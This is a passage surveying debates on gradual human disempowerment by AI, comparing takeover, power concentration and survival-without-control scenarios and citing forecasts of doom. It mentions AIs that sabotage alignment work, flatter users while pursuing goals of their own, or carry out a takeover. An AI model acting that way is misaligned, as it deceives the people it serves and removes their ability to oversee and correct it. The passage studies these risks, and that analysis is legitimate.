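In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this process would disempower everyone unless the AIs were also misaligned. People would lose their wages but still own capital, and well-behaved AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. AIs might produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume, and they would tend to copy those who were visibly doing well.

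Davidson finds it especially hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them and truthful AI advisers would warn them in time to coordinate. He expects the process to concentrate power in a small elite. He guesses that everyone losing power despite good technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

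This would be little comfort to most people, who would still have no say in the future. Its quality would depend on the values of the few who did. *Considerations* points out that a whole society's combined preferences are more moderate and more reliably kind than those of one person picked at random.

In another debate, a defender of the gradual argument offered a simple model in which two teams compete, each made up of people and AIs. One team tells its AIs to gain as much power as possible, and the other adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win and that its people would lose power.

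A critic answered that the second team's AIs could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use whatever the AIs won. Keeping those people alive would take few resources, since feeding all of humanity now takes about 1% of the world's economic output. If the AIs were aligned, the careful team would win almost half the time.

The careful team would do worse if it had to solve alignment during the race. Suppose its lead over the other team is equally likely to be anywhere from minus three months to plus three. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only if its lead was more than a month, which happens one time in three. If that month gives it a 50% chance of solving alignment, it keeps control in one case out of six. The critic saw this as a single loss caused by misalignment. The defender expected the careful team to keep losing time to safety, because people need strong evidence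 before they can responsibly trust even a well-aligned AI, and less careful rivals won't wait for that evidence.

The two sides also disagree about whom the AIs would serve. Defenders of the gradual argument point out that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and run most AIs. An AI that faithfully served a government might refuse to help citizens change it. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of a post about the risk replied that corrigible AI would solve this problem, since people could still correct the AI. That helps only if the AI accepts corrections from the people who need to make them.

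Davidson also asks whether AIs could stay only slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment during that time. If they were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. Otherwise they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

But he constructed a more convincing version of the scenario than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading companies in several rival regions compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and pursue some goals of their own. People who rely on these AIs adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the view that nobody should judge an AI for wanting paperclips. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks.

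Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that gradual scenarios include many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that slow it down. In real societies, people organize, strike, vote and fight, often because of what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected to lose control to AI might revolt long before they lost it.

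This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that people would win or that the conflict would be safe. Jedlička himself thinks the worst disruptions may come from the social reaction to AI. A war over AI could kill many people who would have lived through a quiet loss of control.

### Whether these worlds last

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive a gradual loss of power for long. A commenter in the *Considerations* discussion gave a general reason to expect this, which is that whoever stops supporting people gains an advantage in a ruthless competition for resources. Most dystopias would therefore turn into extinction fairly quickly, unless some constraint on the AIs prevented it.

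If the commenter is right, people's survival depends heavily on how they lost control. An AI that builds a shelter or arranges comfortable lives already has some motive for keeping people alive, and may protect that motive from change. If people lose control by accident, there may be no AI with such a motive. They could live much better than people in a shelter and still be in more danger.

Decay in these worlds is far from certain, since the AIs might agree to limit their competition, as they might in a race after a takeover. But the possibility of decay greatly affects how the two targets compare. Suppose that out of 100 futures, 30 end in early extinction, 60 lead to survival without flourishing and 10 lead to flourishing.

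| Share of the 60 that later end in extinction | Futures in which people last | How many times larger survival is than flourishing | Extra bits needed for flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Half | 40 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 16 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 10.6 | 1.06 | 0.1 |

If nearly all these worlds die out, lasting survival is almost as small a target as flourishing. The gap also shrinks if people recover. If half of the 60 worlds later became good ones and the rest lasted, survival would be only 1.75 times as large a target as flourishing. Recovery would be very difficult after a takeover by an AI that protected its goals, but it is more plausible after a gradual loss of control, as long as people can still change course. Sienicki and Sienicki count such a loss as existential only once people have permanently lost that ability.

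### What a lesser future is worth

A person who cares mainly about people alive today might not mind if a comfortable world ended in 10,000 years. One of Nesov's commenters argued that people judge a future by comparing it with the present, and that nobody now owns or relies on distant galaxies. Nesov answered that humanity could probably claim them if it prepared properly before building superintelligence, so giving them up is a loss.

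The disagreement can reverse people's priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy turns 10 out of 100 possible futures from extinction into comfortable worlds, while another turns one comfortable future into a flourishing one. For someone who values only existing people's lives, extinction might score 0, a comfortable world 0.95 and a flourishing one 1, which makes the first policy 190 times as valuable as the second. For someone who values all reachable resources equally, the second policy is vastly better, because a comfortable world uses only about one star in 10²² and so scores almost nothing.

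Many people hold a view in between. Another of Nesov's commenters thought, much as Moorhouse does, that even 1% of humanity's potential could make a splendid future, and preferred to reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for losing more than 99.999% of that potential. By Nesov's count, people would still have to keep about 40,000 galaxies to avoid a catastrophe under that rule, so a splendid civilization that could never leave the Solar System would count as one.

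The same commenter proposed a measure based on recent history that avoids this result. One unit is the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and a future worth 1,000 units or less counts as extremely poor. That threshold equals a trillion very happy lives. A steady population of 100 billion such people in the Solar System, each living for a century, would reach it in 1,000 years. A shelter that held a million equally happy people would need 100 million years.

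This measure matches the common feeling that survival only in a shelter would be a disaster, while a lasting, happy civilization in the Solar System would not. It also makes duration important, since a comfortable world that collapsed after a century would not meet the threshold. People who want to fill the galaxies with good lives will find that threshold far too low, but it lets them say how bad a future is without implying that every future short of the best is bleak.

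### Forecasts that separate death from loss of control

People often state the probability of "doom" without saying whether it includes survival without control. Nesov points out that someone could consistently give doom a 20% chance and existential catastrophe a 90–98% chance. The title of his post refers to defending a modest claim when challenged but otherwise relying on a bolder one. A low chance of doom is easier to defend than a low chance of existential catastrophe, and listeners may take the first as evidence for the second. Nesov mentions an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put existential risk at 0–10%. That view would be unusual if Mann was using Bostrom's definition, but more ordinary if he meant extinction.

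Christiano separated the possibilities in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He gave these probabilities:

- 22% that AIs take over, either the ones people build or later ones that those AIs build.
- 20% that most humans die within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete. A takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for the other 9.
- 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same 10 years.

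He therefore gave a 26% chance that people would ruin the future without most of them dying. More than half of that came from causes other than takeover, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He called the numbers unstable, and they are now more than three years old.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another group of respondents, asked only about such disasters caused by an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower disaster can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers depended heavily on the wording. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who saw a 10% chance that everyone would die could have given the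 same answer as one who saw a 10% chance that people would live on without power.

One participant in the LessWrong debates estimated that if developers build artificial general intelligence within a few years, humanity has a 90% chance of being disempowered and a 30% chance of going extinct. If the first figure includes the second, this person gave people a 60% chance of surviving without control, twice the chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of staying in charge.
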